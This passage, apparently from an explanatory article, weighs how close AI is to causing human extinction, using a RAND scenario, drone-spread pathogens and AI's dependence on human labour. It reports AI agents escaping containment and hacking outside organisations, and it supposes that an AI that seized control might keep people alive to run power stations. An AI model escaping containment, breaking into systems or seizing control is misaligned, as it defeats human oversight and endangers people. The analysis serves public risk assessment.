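
The study considered what abilities AI would need to cause extinction, and AI has quickly gained some of them. According to The Sociable's summary, AI could do great damage if people gave it enough access to critical systems. By August 2026, Gizmodo was reporting that AI agents had escaped containment and hacked into outside organisations.

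These break-ins show that AI can now get into some systems without people granting it access, but not that it could get into nuclear command systems, which are far better protected.

RAND's disease scenario also included drones that spread pathogens, and armed forces now use autonomous drones in war. But flying a drone is one of the easier parts of that scenario. AI would still have to make the pathogens, load the drones and reach people in hiding.

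The requirement that AI survive without people has held up much better. RAND expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra says self-sufficient AI would need things like mines, factories, chip plants and robots to run them. Nothing like that exists yet. Gates said in August 2026 that the bad effects of AI were imminent, except for robots. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios.

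AI's need for human workers is a less permanent barrier to extinction than the ones that limit nuclear war. Today's warheads cannot be engineered to produce as much soot as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, but many companies are trying to build robots that can do human work. AI that had already taken control could also keep some people alive to run its power stations until it no longer needed them.
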